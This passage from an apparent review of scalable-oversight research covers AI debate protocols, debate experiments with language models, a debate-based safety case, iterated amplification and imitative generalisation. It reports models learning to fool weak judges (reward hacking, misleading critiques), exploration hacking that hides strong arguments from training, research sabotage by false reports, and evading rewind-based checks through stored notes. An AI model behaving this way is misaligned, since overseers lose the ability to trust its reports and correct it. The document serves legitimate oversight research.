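The three then worked with Brown-Cohen on *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, which presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim and says which subclaims are true. Bob can either show that too few errors would overturn the conclusion, in which case Alice loses immediately, or pick a subclaim at random to debate further. In the drug example, if the conclusion is false, at least 15 of the 60 studies Alice cites must be false. Bob can therefore pick one without any idea of where the errors are and still have at least a one in four chance of hitting a false study. Ten random picks would miss them all only about 6% of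 the time.

Honest play is now the best strategy whatever the opponent does, and the guarantee holds for each question separately. The argument must meet the same requirement as before, and the paper proves that this requirement can't be relaxed much within this framework. If ρ is the best stability available at each of *d* levels, any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs on the order of ρ^*d* judgements to find a false subclaim. Handling less stable arguments efficiently would require some knowledge of how human judgements are structured.

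Barnes and Christiano concluded in 2020 that a judge could trust an argument only if it was small or robust. Doubly-efficient debate makes the idea of a small argument precise, and stability does the same for robustness.

### Doing without an honest opponent

All of these protocols need a capable model on the honest side. If both models are untrustworthy, or one is much weaker than the other, the judge may have no model to point out the errors. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) replaces the two debaters with a single model, which must convince the judge that it carried out a procedure correctly. As in doubly-efficient debate, the procedure can include human judgements or database lookups.

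No such method works for every procedure. If the result depends on every one of a million human judgements being right, the judge has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore consider procedures whose result stays the same when up to a share ε of the human answers are wrong. If the model claims a false result, more than a share ε of the answers it reports must be wrong, so random checks will find a wrong one. The number of checks needed is roughly proportional to 1/ε, however many judgements the procedure contains.

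They think this robustness is natural where people are involved, since a result that a few human mistakes could change would not mean much. Developers could add robustness by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That would help more with careless mistakes than with mistakes most people would make.

Chen and colleagues also give a protocol for procedures that aren't robust, which works if a low-degree polynomial can represent the source of the answers. Developers can convert a database into this form with a standard method. Human judgement is harder to fit because nobody has a complete table of people's answers to convert.

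*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) keeps the robustness condition and makes checking much less work. A developer can save a copy of a model's state, ask it a question, restore the saved state and ask it another. The model can't adjust its second answer to fit the first because the restored state contains no record of the first question. The 2019 version of debate used saved copies for a similar purpose in cross-examination. In a test where an image classifier stood in for the human, the judge needed about 76 of the classifier's answers to check a procedure, even when the procedure itself used 67 million. At that size, checking took about an eighth as long as running the whole procedure.

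The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the developer doesn't rewind. This may be easy to prevent for a chatbot, but an agent that can write files or send messages would need a much more tightly controlled environment.

| Protocol | What it no longer needs | What it still needs or adds |
|---|---|---|
| *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* | A strategy for Bob that is fitted to Alice's | The same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate |
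| Chen and colleagues | A truthful second model | A procedure that someone has specified in advance and that tolerates some wrong answers, or a source of answers with the right algebraic form |
| Guan and colleagues | A truthful second model, and the cryptography in the fastest earlier version for robust procedures | The same robustness, and a model with no memory outside the saved state |

The 2026 protocols require less of the models than earlier ones did, but at least as much of the justification. The single-model protocols are stricter than debate in one respect, because someone has to write down how the human judgements combine into a result before the checking starts, whereas in a debate Alice can work out how to split her claim as she goes. None of the protocols can handle a verdict like the radiologist's, which can't be broken into judgements that someone else could make.

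### When the person checking makes mistakes

In these proofs, human judgements are the standard of correctness, so a person can be inconsistent but can't be wrong about what is being checked. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) covers a person who questions one model and may carry out a check incorrectly. For example, a conference organiser who wants to know whether a schedule has any conflicts picks one requirement at random, such as a speaker not being in two rooms at once, and checks it against the records. If there are ten requirements and at least one conflict, a check done correctly has at least a 10% chance of finding a conflict.

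The organiser accepts the schedule after a set number of successful checks and rejects it after the first failure. More checks make it harder for a bad schedule to pass, but they also give a good schedule more chances to fail through a mistake. If each check lets a bad schedule through at most 90% of the time, even counting human mistakes, it takes 29 checks to bring the chance of accepting one below 5%. If the model answers adequately 99% of the time and the organiser checks correctly 98% of the time, a good schedule is guaranteed only a (0.99 × 0.98)^29, or 42%, chance of passing. Raising both figures to 99.9% brings this to 94%.

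An argument can therefore be too long for a real person to check reliably, even if a person could check each of its steps. Splitting the work into smaller pieces helps only if each piece becomes easy enough to check to make up for the larger number of pieces. Zhang and colleagues prove that splitting can help under assumptions about effort and fatigue, but their simulations used language models in place of people, so they don't show how often it helps people.

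### What happens when language models debate

Most of the recent experiments use a shorter form of debate than the theory describes. One model proposes a solution, another criticises it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tried this on programming problems, visual logic puzzles and competition mathematics. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposer. For comparison, the judge also saw "consultancies", in which the proposer explained its solution and nobody criticised it. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate judges were with debate:

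| Task | Debater and judge | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 10.9 | 4.2 to 17.6 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 10.8 | 5.0 to 17.5 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 7.6 | 5.2 to 9.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 1.3 | −0.4 to 3.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.6 | −2.2 to 3.4 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 5.0 | 1.8 to 8.1 |
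| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 2.5 | 1.0 to 4.1 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 1.5 | −0.5 to 3.4 |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge was strong enough to use the criticism. The judges that gained nothing tended to summarise the arguments instead of checking them, and made basic arithmetic mistakes when they did check.

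Even some judges that gained from debate may not have been checking much, because a judge can do well by following a critic that is usually right. When Qwen3.5-122B was paired with 35B, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classifies correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge mostly accepted the critic's opinion without checking it. An earlier version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends finding out, before using debate on a new kind of task, whether the judge treats a critique as a reason to verify the solution or simply as testimony.

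The experiment provides little evidence about long argument trees, because letting the debaters reply to each other made almost no difference. On a scale where 1 is perfect, judges using the Gemini models scored 0.906 with rebuttals and 0.896 without. One commenter objected that the set-up was closer to a grader with an assistant than to debate, because the critic had no incentive to oppose the proposer. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it was not adversarial and said they planned to train models in adversarial games as well.

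In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train models to win debates. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both debaters, Alice and Bob. Alice solved a competition mathematics problem, and Bob argued that her solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then decided whether her final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of eight verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

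Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. Her rewards kept rising while the accuracy of her answers peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With Bob, her accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain at the peak is small, but the stability matters more in practice because, on tasks without known answers, developers couldn't see when accuracy had started to fall and wouldn't know when to stop training.

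Bob learned to fool the judge too. In early runs with no word limit on his critiques, he won almost every debate, so the researchers limited them to 150 words. In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that his critiques still included capital letters, bold type and demands that the judge reject a "catastrophic" flaw. They don't mind if Bob lies, since users would see only Alice's first answer, but they worry that the word limit may also keep out substantial criticism.

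Kenton and colleagues compare their results with an experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, in which reinforcement learning on debate games made the proposer more accurate, while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Judge hacking got worse during training. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could already solve most of the easier problems Wells and colleagues used, and that its private reasoning was limited to 768 tokens (short pieces of text). Together, the results suggest that a proposer can improve even when the judge's verdicts are unreliable, and that the details of the game strongly affect how unreliable they become.

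Competition mathematics, programming and logic puzzles have answers that a program can score. Their solutions also usually come with steps that someone can check, such as a derivation or a test case. The experiments therefore used tasks where a checkable justification almost certainly exists. They provide evidence about whether critics find errors and whether judges know when to believe the critics, but not about how much of a model's knowledge has such a justification. Elasky and colleagues say they are unsure whether their results will carry over to less clear-cut tasks.

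*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* moves away from such tasks. In this study, AI systems debated factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change before judges with strong prior beliefs. These claims rest on a large body of evidence rather than a short derivation. But other people had already gathered and argued over that evidence, so the study doesn't test knowledge that a model has but people have never put into words.

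### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might make one for an AI system that does AI research inside a company. The paper considers the danger that the system sabotages research, for example by reporting false results.

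In their scenario, one copy of the system answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another copy works in a data centre with no outside connection. It might spend 12 hours on a task that would take a person one or two weeks, after which it returns a report and the developers reset the data centre. The developers train the system through debate and continue training it while it is in use. They would have to defend four claims:

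1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that share small while the system is in use.
4. In this setting, a small share of wrong answers can't lead to an unacceptable outcome.

The second claim depends most on step-by-step checking. Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind, so the model's arguments must be stable and end in questions people can judge. They also assume that people, or models imitating them, answer those questions correctly often enough. To make this more plausible, they consider only conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, excluding those that involve value judgements.

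It is unclear how many of those questions have suitable arguments. One of their examples is the question of which rule for storing context works best when a model operates a computer. A researcher could support an answer with measurements, and the conclusion could still hold if several of them were wrong. But an experienced researcher's sense that one research direction is more promising than another may be closer to the radiologist's judgement. Buhl and colleagues say that the safety case would not break when stability fails, because the protocol returns no answer, but that the protocol would be of little use if this happened for a large share of questions. If a company then trained the system on the unanswered questions by another method, it would need a separate argument that the system's answers to them were honest.

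The first claim has a different weakness, called exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strong arguments during training so that training never reinforces them. For example, Bob might never raise the objections that would expose Alice, and Alice's answers would then appear to have survived serious criticism. Buhl and colleagues say nobody currently knows how to rule this out, and they expect that doing so will require new methods for examining what happens inside a model.

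## Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification, the proposal by Christiano that inspired debate, builds an argument tree from the bottom up, whereas the judge in a debate follows one path through such a tree. A person answers a hard question with the help of a model that can answer slightly easier ones. Developers then train the model to imitate these answers, and the person uses the improved model to answer even harder questions.

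### The training loop

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe four processes that run side by side:

1. A person takes a question and asks the current model a series of subquestions, reading each answer before choosing the next. The person then answers the original question.
2. Developers train a second model to predict what the person does, including which subquestions they ask and how they combine the answers.
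3. This second model takes the person's place and works through many more questions with the current model's help.
4. Developers train the current model to give the resulting answers directly, without splitting the question.

At first the model's answers are random, so it can learn only what the person can work out alone. After that, the person can give the model the simple parts of a question and work on the rest. The answers don't need an outside score, because the person sets the standard by choosing subquestions and weighing the replies.

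One of the paper's examples is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Suppose one is a tram line and the other a network of bus lanes, and the model can so far answer only questions that a person could answer in a few minutes.

In the first round, the person compares construction costs. They ask the model what similar projects cost, how long the routes are, and what is unusual about this city. The model answers that trams cost about $40 million per kilometre and bus lanes about $8 million, that both routes are 15 kilometres long, and that the tram needs a $100 million bridge. The person calculates that the tram would cost $700 million and the bus lanes $120 million. Other people compare passenger numbers and look for risks in the same way. Developers train the model on all these answers until it can make such comparisons in one step.

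In the second round, the person has to say which design is better. They ask the improved model to compare the costs, compare the usefulness and list the risks. According to its answers, the tram would cost $580 million more, carry 20,000 more passengers a day and be more likely to open late. The person decides whether the extra passengers are worth the money and the risk. Training the model on that decision teaches it a value judgement as well as facts, and it can then compare whole designs directly.

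If each person asks three subquestions, that last answer represents the work of 13 people: one at the top, three below, and nine below them. After ten rounds, it would represent the work of 88,573 people. But the model is trained only on the answers, so it may reach them by a method that doesn't resemble the tree of subquestions.

Splitting a task among copies of the model doesn't have to be efficient. Christiano and colleagues say that if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the result is still worth imitating.

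### The ideal behind the loop

With unlimited rounds and perfect imitation, the loop would produce HCH (short for "humans consulting HCH"), but real training can only approximate it. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* gives the example of chess. HCH could play perfectly by having different people examine every possible continuation, but no training method could compress all that work into a model that answers quickly.

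If HCH reaches a right answer by sound steps, the record of who asked what is a locally checkable justification, because a human took each step. The reverse is also roughly true. If a true answer has an argument tree, the people in HCH can rebuild it by each asking about the subclaims below their own claim. The factored cognition hypothesis can therefore be stated as a claim about HCH.

In amplification, people have to find ways to split a question themselves, while in debate a model proposes the split and the human only has to judge it. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* points out that a good split may exist even if the person isn't clever enough to think of it. Amplification also needs suitable splits at every level of difficulty. If answers to the hardest questions the model can handle don't help anyone answer slightly harder ones, the model stops improving.

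### Knowing everything the model knows

To catch a dangerous plan, a supervisor needs more than right answers to the questions people happen to ask. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define a stronger property, which he calls ascription universality. A question-answering system A has this property if it is better informed than any computation C that is somewhat simpler than A. C could be the entire process of training a neural network and running it on new data.

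"Better informed" can't mean more accurate about everything, since even learning a true fact will push some estimates the wrong way. Christiano defines it from the viewpoint of an observer. Let E be the observer's expectations, and let E_A and E_C be those of A and C. For every quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the beliefs of A and C, the definition requires:

E[X | Φ(E_A, E_C)] = E[E_A[X] | Φ(E_A, E_C)]

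Suppose the observer learns that A gives a 30% chance of rain and C gives 70%. If A is better informed, the observer's estimate should be 30%, because A has already accounted for anything useful C knows.

Christiano illustrates the universality requirement with a computation that proposes a computer design containing a hidden backdoor. A universal system must detect the backdoor if it would work. But a tree of people could correctly answer questions about the computer's speed and price without discovering the backdoor.

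In another of Christiano's examples, a program forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers that must satisfy certain mathematical constraints. One entry is the forecast. The others in effect express beliefs about other things in the world, but they aren't labeled. A tree of people could learn from the program's track record to trust its forecasts and pass them on. The tree would then answer the question about the market as well as the program does, but it still couldn't interpret the rest of the program's knowledge. Christiano says the hard part is learning how to interpret the other entries and whether to trust them.

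He doesn't expect every good method of reasoning to have a clean argument for it. Instead, he hopes a tree could look for an interpretation of the table that explains both its constraints and its success more simply than two separate explanations would. He calls this discussion speculative and doubts that practical versions of HCH or debate would be universal without an additional mechanism.

### How small the pieces can be

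A long message from a model may mislead or manipulate the person who reads it. Their answer then becomes training data, so the damage carries over into later rounds. Christiano therefore imagines limiting people to a set of possible messages small enough that they would respond reasonably to any of them. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* calls a person who works this way a low-bandwidth overseer.

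Wei Dai objected to this restriction in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, using translation as his example. Translators learn from whole sentences in context, and can use much of that knowledge only when given a sentence in context. If the system splits the sentence into small pieces and gives each to a different person, they can't use that knowledge, even if they are all excellent translators. Dai thought the same might happen to corrigibility, the disposition to help people correct an AI system and stay in control of it. People apply their sense of what corrigibility requires while thinking about what a request means, and they can't do that with only a fragment of the request. He saw no clear solution, because large pieces could corrupt the people the system learns from and small pieces would leave out what it needs to learn.

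Christiano replied that people limited to small inputs can still express far more than a hand-written program. He added that a method can be useful even if it is extremely slow when carried out in small pieces, because amplification may turn it into something fast enough to compete. But he concedes in *Towards formalizing universality* that limiting people's inputs removes some of their knowledge, so the resulting tree can't be universal from the viewpoint of someone who still has that knowledge.

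One commenter asked why anyone should trust a judgement made from such an impoverished viewpoint. Christiano compared this to convincing someone that they would expect an AI system to turn out well if they knew little chemistry. The system might still cause a chemical disaster that a chemist would have foreseen, but he thought this person should on the whole expect no safety problem. This is reassuring only if the missing knowledge has little to do with safety, and Dai worried that safety might depend on exactly that knowledge.

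Short messages also require more work before training starts. According to *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, developers must first find a capable and corrigible way to split tasks into small pieces. Short messages also make the factored cognition hypothesis harder to satisfy, because a person must be able to judge each step from so little text.

### Tests of decomposition

Christiano and colleagues tested the whole loop on five kinds of puzzle. In one, the model had to work out where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle has been repeated up to 63 times. Forty shuffles are the same as 20 shuffles done twice, so the question is easy to split. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, though it used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split questions, whereas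 ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a program did the splitting, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

Testing this with people is hard. Barnes told Filan that a tree with 30 nodes takes 30 people who haven't seen the rest of it, while a debate takes only two debaters and a judge.

Goldhaber and Evans describe a simpler test from 2018 in *Solving math problems by relay*. Each of 103 programmers worked on a mathematical programming problem for ten minutes, then handed their notes and code to someone new. The problems would have taken one person 20 to 90 minutes. In 48 hours of total work, the volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. On one problem, a mistake in a single line of code remained at the end of a chain of 41 people because nobody had time to understand enough of the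 program to find it. One participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Goldhaber and Evans draw only weak conclusions, since the players were inexperienced and might have developed better strategies with practice.

Ought, a research organisation that worked on factored cognition, also tried asking people to judge arguments that others had already split up. In an experiment that Ought (2020) reported, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step, and at least four judges rated every step. The claim counted as accepted only if every step passed. The analysis covers 49 argument trees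 and 2,722 judgements:

| What judges saw | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| The claim with quotations | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Separate steps, with subclaims | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

These figures overstate how well the method worked, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the results. Under another reasonable rule, accuracy with subclaims was 59%, and only 60% of accepted claims were true. Ought also says the results don't show whether adding subclaims made a significant difference.

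Under the second rule, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight cases they overlooked that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists, which seemed to fit quotations that referred to the characters as "kids" and "brats". The rest of the review made clear that they were immature adults, but the evidence was too scattered for a short quotation to convey. This is close to Dai's point about translation, since someone reading the whole review would probably have understood.

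In a comment on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), Dai said the results didn't seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had talked about.

Other researchers tried decomposition with language models. EleutherAI used it to get GPT-3 to do arithmetic it couldn't otherwise do. In 2021, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise books by summarising short passages and then summarising the summaries. A person could judge each step without reading the book. The same way of splitting the task worked for every book, whereas questions like the one about transit need a new split each time.

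*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) tries to avoid this difficulty by splitting the supervision among experts in different fields instead of splitting the task. Each expert can give a complementary label, which rules out an answer without identifying the right one. A heart specialist, for example, may be able to say that an illness isn't a heart condition without knowing what it is. This method needs no step-by-step justification, but it needs experts who can recognise wrong answers in their own fields.

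*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is pessimistic about using decomposition for tasks that are hard to judge. It argues that the subtasks would still require judgement, and that existing methods can't recombine uncertain subanswers that depend on each other. Suppose the model is 90% sure of its cost estimate for the tram and 90% sure of its passenger estimate. If the errors are independent, there is a 1% chance that both estimates are wrong. If both rest on the same population forecast, the chance could be as high as 10%. A person who receives the estimates separately can't tell which case applies. The criticism may be too strong for prover-estimator debate, where the estimator gives a probability for each combination of subclaims, but it applies to the basic amplification loop.

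None of these experiments trained a model over repeated rounds on questions that people had to figure out how to break into smaller ones. It is still unknown whether amplification would work on such questions.

### Questions the model can't answer

A problem similar to obfuscated arguments can arise in amplification, even though there is no dishonest debater to build them. In the comments on Barnes and Christiano's report, Barnes described the equivalent as a decomposition that includes questions the model can't answer.

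Suppose the person comparing transit designs asks how many people will ride the tram in 2045. A helper splits this into how many people will live near the line and how many of them will work in the city centre. Further helpers ask which firms will move away and how many employees will work from home. Every split is sensible, but the model has no way of answering some of the questions at the bottom. If it gives plausible figures anyway, they pass up the tree, and the person at the top receives an estimate that looks the same as one built on good data. Barnes said that people can't always tell the two kinds of estimate apart without unpacking the entire tree.

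A model could instead say when it doesn't know. In the 2018 puzzles, the splitting program returned a question mark whenever the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive. This works when ignorance leads to visible contradictions, but invented figures for a city in 2045 can be consistent with each other. Rejecting every tree that contains an unanswered question would also rule out most forecasts, including useful ones.

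Barnes planned to write a longer post about this. A later commenter couldn't find one and asked whether the problem explained why interest in amplification seemed to have declined so much.

### What amplification needs from the three conditions

Amplification works only if the people in the loop can find a locally checkable justification and judge its steps using only the messages they are allowed to read. To catch hidden dangers, such justifications must also cover everything the model knows that bears on its plan, including facts nobody thought to ask about.

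The model's ability to find errors matters mainly when it can't answer a subquestion. In debate, an opponent is rewarded for exposing a bad step, but the basic amplification loop has no such opponent. However, Barnes told Filan that false but highly convincing arguments are a problem for debate and only might be one for amplification, presumably because no model in the loop is rewarded for winning.

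The person at the top of the tree has the most trouble knowing when to rely on an answer, because they see only a few subanswers and none of the work behind them. Ought's judges were in a similar position and tended to be too trusting. For most steps, their average estimate of the probability that the claim was true was above 50%, even when the expert who wrote it knew it was false. Christiano, Cotra and Xu also object in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that even a tree people could trust might need too many resources to compete with ordinary training.

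## Imitative generalisation and knowledge learned from data

Debate and amplification both need an argument that people can check in pieces, and there may be no such argument for knowledge learned from many examples. Imitative generalisation is a proposal for that kind of knowledge. Developers search for a set of general lessons that people find believable and can use to predict the examples, and people then apply the lessons to new cases. Christiano (2020) introduced the idea in *Learning the prior*. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains a simplified version and calls it more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

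### Searching for lessons people can use

Suppose D is a set of past cases with known answers, and D* is a set of new cases without answers. Ordinary machine learning trains a network on D and runs it on D*. Many rules may fit D equally well, and which one the network learns depends on its prior, meaning what its design and training favour before it sees any data. If the cases in D* are of a different kind, the rule it learned may not work on them. Imitative generalisation uses people's prior instead of the network's.

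Let z be a candidate set of lessons. The method has five steps:

1. People say how plausible z is before they look at the data. This gives prior(z).
2. For each case x in D with answer y, people assume that z is true and say how likely y is. This gives P(y | x, z).
3. A search looks for the z that maximises log prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), where the sum covers every case in D. The best one is z*.
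4. People use z* to answer a random sample of the cases in D*.
5. Developers train a model to imitate those answers, and it handles the rest of D*.

The search may try far more candidates than people could rate, so developers train models to predict people's judgements in the first two steps. They have to keep retraining these models as the search moves on to new kinds of z. Barnes suggests asking people which of two candidates is more plausible, since few could give a numerical estimate of how plausible a single candidate is.

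The expression in step 3 is Bayes' rule in logarithmic form, so z* is the candidate a person would find most probable after learning everything they could from D. People decide how what they learned from D applies to D*. The final model only has to imitate them on cases drawn from the same pool as its training examples, which is a much easier kind of generalisation for a neural network.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022), a critical overview, repeats Rohin Shah's point that training gives the model an incentive to answer as people would but doesn't determine why it does so. A model with some other goal could imitate people for as long as that was useful, so this training doesn't guarantee that the model is safe.

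### Huskies on snow

Barnes illustrates the method with photos of dogs. The people labelling them know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart, and they have no guidebook. Every husky in the labelled photos happens to be standing on snow, but some huskies in the new photos are on grass.

Two rules fit the labelled photos equally well. The first is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf. The second is that a photo with many white pixels in its bottom half shows a husky. A network could easily learn the second rule and would then fail on photos of huskies on grass.

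The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose there are 100 labelled photos, and people following either rule give the correct label a probability of 90% every time. Before looking at the photos, they give the wolf rule a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right and the snow rule 1 in 1,000,000. With logarithms to base 10, the scores are:

| Rule | Log prior | Log likelihood of the labels | Total |
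|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like a wolf | −3.0 | −4.6 | −7.6 |
| White pixels | −6.0 | −4.6 | −10.6 |

The wolf rule scores three points better, a factor of 1,000, and the whole difference comes from the prior. People who don't know what a husky is still know that the name of a breed should depend on the dog, not the ground under it. Someone using the wolf rule will probably label a photo of a husky on grass correctly.

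The prior counts only once, while every extra photo adds to the likelihood. White pixels are easier to judge than a resemblance to a wolf, so suppose the snow rule lets people assign 95% probability to the correct label. With 100 photos, the snow rule scores −8.2 and still loses to the wolf rule. With 1,000 photos, it wins, scoring −28.3 against the wolf rule's −48.8. People's sense of plausibility can therefore decide only between rules that fit the data about equally well. To beat the snow rule on 1,000 photos, the search would have to find a more precise description of the dog, perhaps one that covers its ears, tail and markings.

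### What a person has to check

Imitative generalisation requires that people can use the learned knowledge z to make predictions and can judge how plausible z is as a whole. It doesn't require a locally checkable justification for each answer.

The radiologist in the earlier example can't explain step by step how she gets from an X-ray to her verdict. But suppose a search produced a manual of what to look for, and students using it matched her on thousands of old films with known outcomes. If the manual also made sense to people who know some anatomy, they would have a reason to apply it to a new film, even though nobody could prove the verdict. Such a manual may not exist. Barnes considers it a key challenge to know whether there is a human-understandable version of everything a given network has learned.

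The data also provide some protection against explanations that merely sound good, like the one about Bob and the cold weather. People make the predictions from z itself, so a z that sounds good but contains little useful information scores badly.

### Are human priors good enough?

People are bad at judging how likely even fairly simple statements are before seeing evidence, which is arguably the main reason we need science. A method that relies on people's priors may therefore rely on one of their weaker abilities.

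Defenders can reply that science mostly works by collecting data, which affects how well a theory fits. Infinitely many theories fit any set of data, so scientists still need a prior to choose among them, and they usually prefer simple ones. No other prior is obviously better than the human one, either. If people think about the question with the help of amplification or debate and conclude that a network's prior is better than theirs, they can adopt it.

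Trusting a network's prior over people's own would give up much of the protection, though. Barnes described to Filan a z that consists only of an instruction to copy the output of a big neural network. This z gets all the training answers right, but people can't tell from it whether the network's answers to new questions will be reasonable. They have to rate it as less plausible than a z that shows them some of the network's internal structure, which they can hardly do if they have already adopted the network's prior. The reply shows that people have no better starting point than their own priors, but not that those priors are good enough in fields where they have no intuitions.

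### Text, a library or an annotated network

A short text is the easiest z to check, because a person can read all of it and object to any line. But a search over text has no gradient, which ordinary training uses to determine the direction in which to adjust each number. Barnes suggests that people could propose candidates and a model could learn to imitate their proposals. Language models have since made it easier to generate candidates. In *Large Language Bayes* (2025), a user describes a problem in plain language and a language model writes formal probabilistic models of it. The method then combines these models with data to make predictions. This resembles the search for z, except that people do not judge the candidates' plausibility.

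The more serious problem is that some knowledge doesn't fit into words. Pictures could supplement a text about dogs, since people are very good at seeing, but it is much less clear what would help them understand instructions about how proteins fold. Barnes told Filan that writing out everything AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has learned would be horribly inefficient, and that readers would have no idea what was going on. They might be able to follow every instruction in such a text and still have no opinion about whether any of them was plausible. They could then use z, but the method would lose the judgment of z's plausibility that it was supposed to get from them.

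According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Christiano considered a larger z, such as "a full library of books describing important facts about the world", which people would use through debate or amplification. Two models could debate what to predict about a case, assuming everything in the library is true, and quote only the relevant passages. Another model could supply the library's contents on request, breaking complex ideas into simpler ones until a person could read them.

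This helps people use z more than it helps them judge how plausible z is. Someone can use Wikipedia to answer a question without reading all of it, but its overall plausibility depends on every page. Barnes imagined a debater pointing to the part of z that should lower its prior. This again requires a model that can find the errors, because people will overrate z if no debater can locate its bad passages.

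A third option is an annotated network, where z consists of a network's weights and short labels describing what its parts do, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". The search adjusts the weights and labels together. People can leave the low-level work to the network and reason about its larger parts. Barnes compares this to a blind person labelling photos. With text alone, they would have to calculate edges and shapes pixel by pixel, but with labelled detectors for floppy ears, tails and fluffy coats, the task is manageable.

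The labels in an annotated network may be wrong. If the search labels a snow detector as a husky detector, people will do just as well on the training photos. They can reject this z only by looking at the network's structure and noticing that ears, tail and coat have no effect on the answer. Other mistakes show up in the predictions. For example, if a part labelled as a detector of pointy ears distinguishes boats from aeroplanes, people relying on it will mislabel dogs. People can check an annotated network without following every calculation, but nobody knows what kind of labels would give them access to everything it has learned.

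### How plausible is a whole library?

Irving and Hubinger's *Learning the smooth prior* (2022) discusses a difficulty with prior(z) for any large z made up of statements. People may be able to say how likely one statement is, but the method needs the probability that all of them are true together, which depends on how they are related.

Irving's example uses four ways of saying that a husky is a big, fluffy dog like a wolf, and a fifth statement that tomatoes are usually red. If each has a 90% chance of being true, the joint probability of the four husky statements is also about 90%, because they are true or false more or less together. Adding the tomato statement lowers it to about 80%. The difference is much larger with more statements. If 1,000 statements are each 99% likely, their joint probability is about 99% if they all say the same thing, and about 1 in 23,000 if they are independent.

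It would help if the statements fell into separate groups, but a network that generates them can move from huskies to tomatoes in very small steps. Each statement is then closely related to its neighbours, with no clear boundaries between groups.

Shah suggested that if one debater says the text z has a probability of 10^−30 and the other says 10^−24, they could keep halving the text until they disagree about a single sentence. Irving objected that this seemed to assume that the probability of the whole text follows from judgements about one or two statements at a time. Shah answered that people couldn't immediately say how likely the last sentence is given all the others, so the debate would have to continue, but he expected it to be an ordinary debate. Irving didn't know what such a debate would look like, and thought this was some evidence that no workable version exists or that finding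 one would take work.

He still hoped that the probability of z might be computable from the probabilities of small groups of statements, which people could consider one group at a time. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that this can't be true in general. The statements "the roll is 1 or 2", "it is 1 or 3" and "it is 1 or 4" are all true together a quarter of the time, and so is any pair of them. If the last statement is "it is 2 or 3" instead, every pair still has a probability of one quarter, but all three can never be true at once. Someone who looked only at pairs couldn't tell the two cases apart, and a dishonest debater could exploit this. Irving thought an approximate version might be enough if developers understood how it fails, left a safety margin, and let the system admit uncertainty about questions it couldn't resolve.

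### When z is the network's own weights

Any z also has to compete with the network that developers could train on D. Christiano first imagined z as much bigger than a network, with another model holding a compressed version of it. About a year later, he said in a comment quoted in *Notes on Learning the Prior* that he had generally moved away from this view. The weights of a trained network are already a compact representation of what it learned from D, and z only has to do as well as those weights. He now expected that z would have to "reflect something more like the structure of the unaligned neural network".

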